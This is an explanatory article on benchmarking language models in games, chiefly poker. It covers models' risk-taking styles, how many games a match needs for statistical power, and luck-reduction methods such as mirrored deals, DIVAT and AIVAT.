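A player can also choose the wrong level of risk because it misjudges who is stronger. *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that two overconfident players can take less risk than two rational ones, because each thinks it is the favourite and has a lead to protect. A language model that overrates its play could make the same mistake, but the paper did not test AI players.

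### Playing styles of language models

There is some evidence that passive poker players do badly, but beyond that no single style clearly wins.

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs and improve them over five stages. The programs then played a six-player round-robin tournament, with results averaged over several trials to reduce the effect of luck. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. The top models generally wrote balanced or aggressive programs, while the lower-ranked ones wrote more defensive programs. This doesn't show that aggression caused the better results, since a better programmer may also write a program that bets at the right times.

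Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands directly, at tables of ten, in games of 100 hands. A player that lost its chips was out for the rest of that game. The ranking used both chip counts and the order of elimination, so survival had some value. The three models below all did well, with very different styles:

- GPT 5.2 came first. It played relatively many hands and bet steadily.
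- DeepSeek V3.2 chose its hands more carefully, but then bet aggressively and made some of the largest bets.
- Gemini 3 Flash came third with a tight, much less aggressive style.

Llama 4 Maverick did badly because it played many hands, rarely bet, and often folded after putting chips in. But the results were noisy, as a model that finished first with one seating arrangement was eliminated early with another.

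In *Poker Arena*, the passive style also did worst. Kimi K2 made only 0.69 bets or raises for every call, and it lost 12,558 chips. Grok 4 made 3.34 and came second. The winner, Claude Opus 4.6, made a fairly high 2.46 and played 28.6% of its hands, more than most of the others.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether playing styles are stable. Six models played at six-player tables for 30 sessions of 100 hands. In one version, each table held six copies of the same model, and in the other, six different models played together. When playing against copies of themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose to enter between 18% and 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. These gaps were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions. At the mixed tables, four models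 played much as before, but GPT-5.4 entered even more hands and Gemini even fewer.

The two extreme styles also appeared in *Poker Arena*, where GPT-5.4 was the loosest of seven models, entering 32% of hands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the tightest, entering 14.8%. Finding the same styles in two different set-ups makes it more likely that they are real. They didn't lead to clearly different results in *Poker Arena*, where GPT-5.4 lost 1,060 chips and Gemini lost 2,095, a statistical tie.

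The share of hands won is a poor measure of skill in poker because it rewards a player for entering many hands and ignores how much the player loses in the others. At Rong and colleagues' mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%, when an equal share would have been 17%. Rong and colleagues did not use these figures to rank the models' ability.

They also changed the stakes. When one model had only 500 or 100 chips while the others had 1,000, most models entered fewer hands. Most also entered fewer hands when the big blind rose for everyone, in three steps from 10 chips to 200. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by nearly five percentage points with each step.

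Some of this caution is probably a mistake. At the highest level, a stack of 1,000 chips is worth only five big blinds, and folding six hands in a row costs 1.5 of them, or 30% of the stack, so a player can't wait long for a strong hand. But the prompt contained only instructions to choose a legal action and consider things like pot odds. It included no goal or score, so a model that entered fewer hands was not ignoring one.

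### Risk preferences and prompts

Outside poker, researchers usually measure risk preferences by asking models to choose between lotteries, such as a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $110. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would take the second.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary player who always picks the lottery with the higher average payoff. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like the imaginary player, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the question described gains or losses. The experiment used only three base pairs of lotteries, so the exact figures may not carry over to other choices.

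All the models chose the option with the highest average payoff less often when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of the exact probabilities. The change was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Poker is closer to the harder task of choosing from past payoffs, because nobody tells the player the probability that a bluff will work.

When the score is total chips, the ideal player always chooses the option with the highest average chip gain. When the score is games won, it needs to maximize its chance of winning instead, or it will protect leads too little and gamble too little when behind. The lottery tests don't show whether models make this switch.

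*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini were generally more risk-averse than the people whose lottery choices they were supposed to imitate. ChatGPT-4o was the more cautious of the two. Asking in Chinese instead of English also changed the models' choices.

Prompts can shift risk-taking substantially. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. With neutral prompts, the models scored between 23 and 28, which counts as average. Prompts with a risk-taking tone raised the scores to between 31 and 45, and cautious prompts lowered them to between 15 and 25. Models with extra training in following instructions moved the most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 23 to 45 with risk-taking prompts and to 16 with cautious ones. However,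 a model's questionnaire answers may not match how it bets.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested choices in a game where companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company can move safely, or move faster and risk losing everything if it wins. In races among three to five companies, the link between a company's position and its risky moves could change with the model and with the persona the prompt gave the company's executive. The researchers warn against treating the moves as a direct measure of a model's risk preference.

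The same study found that models could recite the rules and still lose track of the state of the game or miscalculate the expected payoff. When the researchers supplied correct arithmetic, some models changed their later moves, so apparent risk-taking can come from a calculation error.

### A battle royale among eleven models

In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) put eleven language models into a shooting game in which the last player alive wins. The models played 30 games on the same map, with random starting positions. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games (43%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was next with five. GPT 5.4-mini, DeepSeek 4 Flash and Kimi K2.6 won none.

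The 13 wins are strong evidence that Grok 4.1 Fast was better at this game. If all eleven players were equal, each would win 2.7 games on average, and some player would win 13 or more in fewer than one tournament in 100,000. Grok 4.1 Fast's true win probability is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 61%.

The three models' lack of wins is much less informative. An average player loses each game with probability 10/11, so its chance of losing all 30 is (10/11)³⁰, or about 6%. With eleven equal players, at least one would go without a win in about half of such tournaments. Grok's success also left only 17 wins for the other ten models. If those ten were equally good, three or more would go without a win about 18% of the time.

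These calculations treat the games as independent, which isn't quite true, because the models kept notes and could change their approach between games.

GPT 5.4 killed 38 opponents, more than any other model, but won only two games, so a ranking by kills would have put it first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won five of the 30 games, the second-most. It often sent messages giving its location and inviting the other players to team up. This seems risky in a battle royale, but it is hard to tell from so few wins whether it helped or hurt.

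### How to check whether risk explains a result

If a player wins more or less often than expected, four checks can help to find out whether risk-taking is the reason.

1. Compare the average margin with the win rate. Divide the average margin by the standard deviation of the margins and look up the bell curve. An average of +5 with a standard deviation of 25 should give a win rate of about 58%. If the player wins only 45% of a few hundred games, its results are probably lopsided, with a few big wins and many small losses. This means that the choice of score will decide which player looks better.

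2. Look at the spread of the margins, and compare it with games in which each player faces a copy of itself. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 when A plays A, 34 when B plays B, and 25 when they play each other. If the two players contribute to the variance independently, it should be the average of the two self-play variances, (10² + 34²)/2 = 628, which gives a standard deviation of 25. In that case, B is responsible for nearly all of the extra spread. In practice, the split is only rough, because an aggressive player also draws its opponent into larger pots.

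3. Check style statistics, such as how many hands each player enters, how often it raises, and how large its bets are. These should be calculated separately for when the player is ahead and when it is behind. When games won count, a player that understands the score should take more risks when it is behind near the end of a game, and fewer when it is ahead. If its style never changes, it is probably not taking the score into account.

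4. Play the match again with the objective stated. For example, the prompt can say that the player with more chips after 100 hands wins and that the margin doesn't matter. Both players should get the same wording, and it should describe the goal without recommending a style. "Play aggressively" would only test whether the model follows the instruction.

In the example with an expected lead of 5, stating the objective might lead the weaker player to stop gambling, which would bring the standard deviation of the margin back from 25 to 10. The better player's win rate would then rise from 58% to 69%. Detecting that rise reliably takes about 300 games under each prompt, but the smaller standard deviation would be obvious after a few dozen. Margins are therefore worth recording even if the official score only counts wins.

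If the new prompt changes who wins, the first match mostly measured how each model interpreted an unclear task. If neither the spread nor the style statistics change, the model may play that way whatever the objective, or it may already have been playing for the intended one. A third match with total chips as the stated score can help separate these explanations, because a model that adapts to the objective should gamble less when behind and keep playing for chips when ahead.

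### Is choosing the right risk part of reasoning well?

There is a good case that knowing when to gamble is a reasoning skill. A player has to know the score, estimate its opponent's strength, work out how much of the game is left, and weigh the expected loss from a gamble against its effect on the chance of winning. Applying Skinner's rule requires all of these. A player that calculates every pot correctly but keeps folding when that guarantees defeat has made a reasoning error. Google presents Game Arena's poker as a test of risk management for a similar reason.

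The counterargument is that a model can take the right amount of risk for a format without having reasoned about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro played almost the same way in Rong and colleagues' games whether the big blind was 10 chips or 200. A model like this will do well if a tight style happens to suit the tournament and badly if the organiser changes the format, though its reasoning is the same in both cases. The questionnaire scores that Wang and colleagues collected suggest that a few words from the organiser could also shift how much risk a model takes.

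A style that suits one game may also be unwanted elsewhere. For most real uses, Liang would prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6's habit of looking for allies to Grok 4.1 Fast's approach, even though Grok won far more games.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the player adjusts its risk-taking to the scoring rule. A model that gambles when it is behind in a match scored by wins, but stops doing so when the match is scored by total chips, deserves credit for handling risk well. If it plays the same way under both rules, the part of its result that comes from risk-taking reflects the format more than the model's reasoning.

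An underdog that correctly decides to gamble is playing well, but its gambling makes the match less likely to identify the stronger player, as in Hvide and Kristiansen's contests. Total chips over a long match is usually a better measure of ability than games won, because it gives players little reason to do anything except seek the highest average. The organiser can still report both, especially if the AI system will have to win single games in practice.

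## Work out how many games you need

The power of a match is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size between the players when the gap exists. If one player has a 60% chance of winning each game, a 40-game match has a power of only about 21%. An organiser can calculate this before the first game and choose a longer match if the power is too low.

The calculation starts with three choices:

1. The smallest gap that matters. If someone would pick the cheaper of two models whenever the better one wins less than 55% of games, there is no point in paying to detect 52%.
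2. The tolerated false alarm rate, which is how often two equal players may produce a score that the organiser takes for a real gap. The usual choice is 5%, counting gaps in either direction (a two-sided test).
3. The power. Most researchers choose 80%, which accepts a one-in-five chance of missing the gap.

### The formula for a win rate

Suppose the better player wins each game with probability p and there are no draws. If the players were equal, the win rate measured over n games would have a standard error of 0.5/√n and would fall within 1.96 standard errors of 50% about 95% of the time. The organiser therefore reports a gap only when the measured rate is at least 1.96 × 0.5/√n away from 50%.

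For the better player, the measured rate scatters around p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 80% of measurements lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below p. The match has 80% power when that point is exactly at the organiser's threshold:

$$p - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.5 + \frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

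This is the two-sided formula from *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page on the share of defective products by NIST, the US standards institute. The starting proportion here is 50%. For a 60% win probability, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 games. The organiser reports a gap only if one player wins at least 111 of them.

| True win probability | Elo difference | Games for 80% power | Games for 90% power |
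|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 29 | 38 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 35 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,904 | 6,563 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Going from a 60% win rate to 55% raises the number from 194 to 783, because the top of the fraction hardly changes while the bottom halves, and the fraction is then squared. For small gaps, n is roughly 2 divided by the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.05 needs about 2/0.0025 = 800 games.

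The other choices matter less. At a 60% win probability, a false alarm rate of 1% raises the number of games needed from 194 to 290. A one-sided test, which looks for a gap in one direction only, lowers it from 194 to 153. A one-sided test is reasonable when a developer only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, and chooses the test before seeing any results.

The formula gives slightly too few games for short matches because it treats the number of wins as continuous. An exact calculation over the possible scores gives a 47-game match a power of about 78%. NIST suggests adding 1 divided by the gap to the number of games, which means five more games at 70% and ten more at 60%.

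A common mistake is to play only until the margin of error of the 95% interval equals the gap. That gives about 50% power, because the measured rate falls below the true one half the time. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many games.

Chess programmers often test changes worth only a few rating points, so they know these numbers well. In *Do You really need 1000s of games for testing?*, a programming forum discussion, Uski suggested that an improvement not visible after 200 games was not significant. Another programmer, Laskos, replied that measuring a rating to within 3 Elo points takes 25,000 to 35,000 games, depending on the share of draws. By the reasoning above, detecting a true 3-point gain with 80% power takes about 53,000 to 74,000 games.

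Richardson posted results for two versions of the program Tinker. One version led with 54% after 246 games, but the other led with 51% after 1,532. After 5,071 games they were about 2 points apart, which was within the margin of error.

### The formula for margins

If the match is scored by margin, such as chips won, the standard deviation σ of a single result replaces the 0.5. To detect an average margin of μ with 80% power, the match needs

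$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2 \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

independent results. In poker, σ is about 130 bb/100, and a direct measurement supports that estimate. Burch and colleagues had a weak program play itself for a million hands with the same blinds and stacks as Game Arena, and the standard deviation was 26 chips per hand. With a 2-chip big blind, that is 13 big blinds per hand, or 130 bb/100.

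Detecting an edge of 20 bb/100 then takes about 33,000 hands, an edge of 10 takes 133,000, and a strong professional's edge of 5 takes 531,000. The humans beat Claudico by 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands, but a match of that length can reliably detect only an edge of about 13 or more. The next match had 120,000 hands, which lowered that threshold only to about 10.5.

Because n depends on the square of σ, estimating the standard deviation 10% too low makes the match about 20% too short. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving a margin for error in the pilot's estimate of the variance. After a 50-game pilot, a sensible margin is a fifth more games.

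*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for comparing two models on a set of exam questions. It separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. In the paper's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Repeating seeds is less useful in games, where new seeds are easy to generate. In the earlier pilot example, the standard deviation was 50 from the cards and 100 from the models' sampling. With those values, detecting an edge of 20 bb/100 takes about 245 games if each has a new seed, but about 392 games (98 seeds) if you play each seed four times.

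### What Game Arena's limits can detect

When the number of games is fixed, the formula also gives the smallest gap that the match can detect reliably. In November 2026, Game Arena allowed at most 40, 80 or 200 games between two models, depending on the game. The table shows the smallest detectable win probability at each limit, for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power and no draws. The costs come from dividing Plomecka and colleagues' total spending on each game by the number of games played.

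| Game | Limit per pair | Detectable win probability | Cost per game | Cost to detect 60% | Cost to detect 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 200 | 60% | $34.82 | $6,800 | $27,300 |
| Chess | 40 | 71.5% | $8.26 | $1,600 | $6,500 |
| Dots and Boxes | 40 | 71.5% | $7.10 | $1,400 | $5,600 |
| Lines of Action | 40 | 71.5% | $6.63 | $1,300 | $5,200 |
| Checkers | 40 | 71.5% | $6.08 | $1,200 | $4,800 |
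| Four in a Row | 80 | 65% | $3.62 | $700 | $2,800 |
| Coin Game | 40 | 71.5% | $2.29 | $440 | $1,800 |
| Dark Hex | 40 | 71.5% | $0.78 | $150 | $610 |
| Word Association | 40 | 71.5% | $0.73 | $140 | $570 |
| Bargaining | 80 | 65% | $0.56 | $110 | $440 |

A win probability of 71.5% is a lead of about 160 Elo points, so 40 games reliably separate only players who are far apart in strength. One player has to win at least 27 of them for the gap to count as real. A player with a true win probability of 55% does that about 8% of the time. Its measured win rate is then at least 67.5%, so a short match that detects a small gap greatly exaggerates it.

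The 200 poker games are enough to detect a win probability of about 60%, which corresponds to an edge of roughly 32 bb/100. That is six times the edge of a strong professional.

Draws reduce the spread of results, so the same number of games can detect a slightly smaller advantage. At the 65% draw rate of the Coin Game match described earlier, 40 games would be enough to detect an expected score of about 63%.

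Plomecka and colleagues describe the limits as "operational settings rather than statistically derived sample sizes" and list the lack of a power calculation as a limitation. Pairs whose order already looks clear play far fewer games than the limit.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played 20,000 hands per pair in their poker tournament. They contrasted this with two earlier benchmarks, PokerBattle, which had about 3,800 hands per model, and PokerBench, which had fewer than 2,000 hands. In heads-up play with a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, 3,800 hands would reliably reveal only an edge of about 59 bb/100 or more. With 2,000 hands, the edge would have to be about 81 bb/100, which is more than a player loses by folding every hand.

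### Why a whole tournament detects more than one pair

These figures consider one pair of models in isolation. Game Arena calculates its ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player one strength and derives every win probability from the difference between two players' strengths. Games against other opponents therefore also help measure the gap between two models.

Suppose A and B each play 40 games against C, and all three are about equally strong. Comparing A and B through C combines the errors of both matches, so it is only as precise as about 20 direct games between A and B. In a round-robin tournament of N equally strong models, each pair has N − 2 such indirect comparisons. Together with the direct match, they measure the gap between the pair as precisely as a direct match with N/2 times as many games.

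If 18 equally strong models each play 40 games against every other model, the tournament measures the gap between any two of them as precisely as 360 direct games would. The gain is smaller when the models differ in strength, because lopsided games carry less information. A game that one side wins 90% of the time provides about a third as much information as an even one. In Game Arena's earlier 18-model chess tournament, the interval for the gap between the top two models ran from −62 to +67 Elo points. A direct match would need about 110 games to be that precise. The tournament could therefore reliably detect a lead of about 92 points between those two models, compared with 160 from their 40 direct games alone.

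The precision of ratings depends on the assumption that one strength per player explains all the results. In Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens tournament, the lower-rated agent clearly won the direct match in 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20. Ratings can estimate quite precisely how a player does against the whole field, but someone who wants to know which of two models beats the other should still look at their direct games.

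### When the budget falls short

At an average of about $35 per poker game, 200 games cost about $7,000 and 780 cost about $27,000. Detecting a 52% win probability would cost about $172,000. Costs depend heavily on which models play. When Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, GPT-5.4 Nano cost $3 and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915. The GPT-5.4 run also took 636 hours, which is more than 26 days if the hands run one after another.

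The simplest response to a small budget of games is to claim less. An organiser who can run only 100 poker games can detect a win probability of at least about 64%, and should say so before the match. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), the main agents each played 2,000 games against a fixed expert program, while agents in broad sweeps played 400 to 600, which the study describes as enough to rank regimes but not neighbours.

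Testing each agent against the same fixed opponent is convenient when there are many agents, but it is an inefficient way to compare two of them. Each agent's win rate has its own error, so when the win rates are near 50%, the comparison takes about four times as many games in total as a direct match. With 400 games per agent, the two win rates have to differ by about 10 percentage points for a reliable result.

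Another option is to play a cheaper game. In chess, one standard deviation of Game Arena's ratings is 414 points, and detecting a gap that size takes about 9 games and costs $75. In poker, one standard deviation is 85 points, and detecting it takes about 134 games and costs $4,700. Chess is the better choice for finding any difference between two models, but it can't show which one handles hidden cards better.

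Cheaper opponents have the same problem. Ananda Kumar ranked his 20 best agents by their games against each other, and again by their games against two language models. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 or −0.28, depending on the method he used for the first ranking. Games against other trained agents would therefore have been a poor substitute for games against the language models.

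Lowering a model's reasoning setting also saves money. In Provost and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3 cost $1,041 at the highest setting and $287 at the next one down. But results from the lower setting may not hold at the higher one.

Reducing variance is often the most efficient option, because each poker hand then provides more information about the same question. Provost and colleagues estimate that adjusting for luck cuts the number of hands needed about tenfold.

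If these measures still can't separate the players, the organiser should not rank them. In Game Arena's poker table, GPT-5.6 Luna is 3.2 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.2, which gives it a win probability of about 50.5%. Confirming that gap in a direct match would take roughly 93,000 games and cost more than $3 million at the average price per game, and almost nobody needs to know which of the two is better.

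In simulations for *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, agents differ from the market consensus by 0.003 to 0.008 points on the benchmark's score. Detecting such gaps with 80% power takes 2,200 to 15,500 predictions, four to forty times the current sample, so the paper concludes that a ranking this fine would take several years.

Grouping agents with similar results is a useful compromise. Ananda Kumar's agents played 200 games against each language model, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. He treats the top four agents as tied, but the best agent (92.8%) is clearly ahead of the worst (82.5%).

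### Power calculated from the observed gap

Putting the measured win rate from an inconclusive match into the power formula doesn't explain why the match was inconclusive, because the power is then calculated from that same result. Suppose a model wins 22 of 40 games, or 55%. If 55% were its true win probability, the match would have had a power of about 8%.

But this number adds no information, because power calculated from the observed gap depends only on the p-value, the probability that equal players would produce a gap at least that large (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001, *The Abuse of Power*). A result exactly on the 5% threshold always gives a power of about 50%, and a weaker result gives less. The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* shows this with 2,000 simulated experiments, in which high p-values always came with low power.

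The 95% interval is more useful here. For 22 wins in 40 games, it runs from about 40% to 70%, so either player could be better, and the model that won 22 could be much better. That range is too wide to justify planning the next match around the observed 55%. If the true win rate is 60%, 194 games are enough, but if it is 52%, the 783 games planned for 55% will probably be too few to detect the difference. A pilot can estimate the spread of results, but the gap to plan for should be the smallest one that matters.

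You can still legitimately calculate power after a match for a gap chosen on other grounds, as with Game Arena's limits above. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) stresses that the usual criticism applies to power based on the observed gap, not to every later calculation. Such a calculation can show that 40 games were too few to detect a 60% player. But Hoenig and Heisey warn against using it to rule gaps out. In one of their examples, a test had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 4 and found nothing significant, yet the 95% interval still included 4.

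## Cancel out luck with mirrored games and luck-adjusted scores

The number of games a match needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation to a third cuts the number of games to about a ninth. Organisers can reduce the standard deviation by replaying the same cards with the seats swapped, or by estimating how lucky each player was and subtracting that from the score.

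### Mirrored games

Mirrored games are two games with the same seed and the players' seats swapped. Poker players call this duplicate play. Each player gets the other's cards in the second game, so good cards help each player once.

*Postgame Analysis of Poker Decisions* (Kan, 2007) gives an example from limit hold'em. Alice gets a ten and a six, Bob gets a jack and a five, and the community cards give Alice a very strong hand. She wins 11 big blinds, but it is hard to tell whether she played well or just had good cards. When they replay the deal with their cards swapped, Bob wins only 6 big blinds because he bets the strong hand more slowly and Alice folds at the end. Over both deals, Alice is 5 big blinds ahead.

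Let σ be the standard deviation of one game and ρ the correlation between a player's results in the two games. (A correlation of −1 means that a good result in one game always comes with an equally bad one in the other, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.) The variance of the pair's average is (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4, or

$$\text{variance of a pair's average} = \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

The average of two unrelated games (ρ = 0) has a variance of σ²/2, so mirroring only helps if ρ is negative. Each mirrored game is then worth 1/(1 + ρ) ordinary games.

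If swapping seats exactly reverses the luck of the cards and changes nothing else, ρ is minus the share of the variance that comes from the cards. That share differs a lot between match-ups. Billings and Kan played 400,000 mirrored pairs of hands between two versions of PsOpti, a limit hold'em program. The standard deviation was 4.75 big blinds for a single hand and 1.64 for a pair's average, so ρ was about −0.76 and each mirrored hand was worth about four ordinary ones. In Game Arena's poker, mirroring lowered the variance by 19%, so ρ is about −0.19 and each mirrored game is worth 1.2 ordinary ones. The two PsOpti versions bet in fixed sizes and followed fixed strategies, so the same cards often led to similar pots. When language models play no-limit games, the two plays of the same cards diverge much more.

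The correlation can also be positive. If the seed sets the starting position of a board game and one model plays some positions well from either side, that model will tend to win or lose both games of a pair. At ρ = 0.25, each mirrored game gives only as much information as 0.8 ordinary games, although mirroring still cancels any advantage of moving first.

The seed should fix the order of the whole deck before play begins. If the program draws each card when it needs it, a different action early in the hand can change all the later cards. The two results in a pair depend on each other, so each pair counts as one observation in the standard error.

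### The 2007 Polaris match

People remember hands, so one person can't play both sides of a deal. Kan reports that an experienced player noticed repeated cards even several thousand hands later. When the University of Alberta's limit hold'em program Polaris played two professionals in 2007, Ali Eslami and Phil Laak therefore played opposite sides of the same cards, each against Polaris, and added up their results. The University of Alberta published these scores:

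| Session | Eslami | Laak | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 | Statistical draw |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 | Polaris won |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 | Humans won |
| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 | Humans won |
| Total | −$2,275 | +$2,670 | +$395 | Humans won |

Polaris seems to be the better player if you look only at Eslami's total, and the weaker one if you look only at Laak's. Much of the difference between the totals probably came from the cards, since one man won while the other lost in three of the four sessions.

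Calling the first session a draw was clearly right. The big blind was $10, so if the scatter was similar to that of the PsOpti programs, the combined score would have a standard deviation of about $330 after only 100 mirrored hands, far more than the $70 gap. The humans' overall lead of $395 is also weak evidence, because the standard deviation would be about $660 after 400 mirrored hands and larger still in a longer match.

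### What mirroring can't remove

Mirroring no longer cancels all the luck of the cards once the players act differently. If one player folds a hand and the other calls with it in the mirrored game, the remaining cards affect only the second game. The players' random choices don't cancel either, and for language models these probably matter more than the cards.

A mirrored match also may not include the situations where the better player has an advantage. After the first 200 mirrored pairs in Billings and Kan's match, the two programs were nearly level, although one had a long-run edge of 11 bb/100. Most of the early lead came between the 300th and 400th pairs.

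Programs that learn during a match cause another problem for mirrored games. Vexbot, an adaptive poker program from the same laboratory, could become aggressive or passive depending on its early hands. The mirrored cards gave it different experiences, so it could play the second half in a different style. Language models that keep notes between games can change in the same way, so the organiser should clear the notes before the mirrored half.

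With more than two players, swapping seats once doesn't cancel all the card luck. In OS Poker, a ladder for AI players, Softmax deals each deck twice and rotates the seats by half a table, which it says cancels the luck of the deal. That works for the cards in two-player games, but at a table of six, each player plays only two of the six starting hands, so much of the luck remains.

### A luck-adjusted score, worked in full

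A luck-adjusted score subtracts the luck in each chance event from the result. That luck is the estimated value of the position after the event minus the value expected before it.

Suppose player A is equally likely to get a jack, a queen or a king. With a king, A wins 2 chips if the opponent calls a bet and 1 chip otherwise, and these are equally likely. With a queen, A is equally likely to win or lose 1 chip. With a jack, A always loses 1 chip. A's true average is (1.5 + 0 − 1)/3, or one sixth of a chip per deal.

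An analyst who doesn't know these averages guesses that a king is worth +1 to A, a queen 0 and a jack −1. The guesses average 0, so the expected value before the deal is 0.

| Card and result | Probability | Estimated value | Luck | Luck-adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, wins 2 | 1/6 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| King, wins 1 | 1/6 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Queen, wins 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Queen, loses 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
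| Jack, loses 1 | 1/3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The adjusted results also average one sixth of a chip, but their standard deviation is 0.69 instead of 1.21, so the analyst can measure A's edge as precisely with about a third as many deals.

Suppose the analyst has the guesses backwards, with −1 for a king and +1 for a jack. The adjusted results become +3, +2, +1, −1 and −2, and their average is still one sixth of a chip. But the standard deviation rises to 1.95, so this is worse than making no adjustment.

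Adjusting for luck doesn't change the average score because, when weighted by the true probabilities of the cards, the guesses' differences from their own average sum to zero. The adjusted score is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many deals. Bad guesses only make it less precise.

Even perfect estimates for the three cards would lower the standard deviation only to 0.65. The remaining variation comes from what happens after the deal, such as whether the opponent calls.

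### DIVAT: scoring the decisions

Another approach is to score each decision directly. Kan introduces it with blackjack, where a player with 11 points facing a dealer's six should double the bet. If the player then draws a four and the dealer makes 20, the player loses two bets despite choosing well. Kan scores the choice as its expected value minus the expected value of the choice a baseline strategy would make. The baseline also doubles here, so the score is zero.

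Poker needs a more careful baseline. An earlier Alberta tool compared each decision with the best decision a player could make if all the cards were face up. This penalises a player for calling with the second-best possible hand when the opponent holds the best one, even though nearly every good player would call.

DIVAT, short for Ignorant Value Assessment Tool with the initial of its inventor, Darse Billings, uses the betting of two straightforward players who can't see each other's cards. It scores each betting round of a limit hold'em hand in four steps:

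1. Rank each player's hand from 0 to 1 against all the hands that an opponent could hold.
2. Use these ranks to work out how the two straightforward players would have bet, without bluffs or traps. In the last round, for example, a player facing a bet of 2 into a pot of 8 folds a hand ranked below 2/(8 + 2) = 0.20. A player makes the first bet with a hand ranked above 0.64.
3. Turn both hands face up and calculate what each player's position is worth after the actual betting and after the baseline betting.
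4. Credit the difference to the player who gained, and add up the rounds.

In Billings and Kan's example, Alfred has an ace and a king, and Betty has a seven and a six. Betty raises before the community cards are dealt, where the baseline would only call, and Alfred raises again. His hand wins in about 60% of the possible outcomes, so the extra betting earns him 0.21 big blinds. He gains another 0.53 by luring Betty into a bet and raising it, and another 0.73 when she calls a bet that the baseline would fold to.

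Only 4 of the 44 remaining cards would let Betty win, and one of them is dealt. Alfred loses 11 big blinds on the hand, but his DIVAT score is +1.46. His last bet and call don't lower that score, because the baseline player would have done the same.

A refined version, which also accounts for likely future betting, gives Alfred 1.19 and, unlike the simpler version, is provably unbiased. Both versions need a record of all the cards, including folded ones.

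DIVAT and mirroring can be combined, but they remove much of the same luck. For the PsOpti match, Billings and Kan estimated how long a match must be to detect an edge of 11 bb/100 at the 95% level. Their figures for the mirrored methods count pairs, so the table converts them to hands.

| Method | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| Chips won | 7,260 |
| Mirrored hands | 1,740 |
| DIVAT | 1,200 |
| Mirrored hands and DIVAT | 900 |

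These lengths give only about 50% power, and 80% power takes about twice as many hands.

In a 7,030-hand match against an earlier PsOpti program, Gautam Rao, a strong human player, won 4.8 bb/100. DIVAT put his advantage at only 1.1 bb/100 and showed that he improved after switching to a less aggressive style. The improvement wasn't visible in the chip count because he was dealt bad cards soon afterwards.

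### AIVAT: correcting for random choices too

DIVAT doesn't correct for the luck in a player's random choices, such as when to bluff. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), by Burch and colleagues, treats such a choice as a chance event, like the roll of a die, and corrects for it too.

It needs the strategy of at least one player, meaning the probability of every action with every hand that the player could hold. Given that, the calculation has three parts:

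1. Replace the actual result with an average over all the private cards that the known player could have held. Each hand's weight is the probability of getting it and then acting as the player did.
2. Correct for each deal of cards, as in the toy example.
3. Correct for each choice by the known player in the same way.

In symbols,

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\sum_h w_h v_h}{\sum_h w_h} + \sum_e \big(\text{average of } u_e - u_e(\text{what happened})\big)$$

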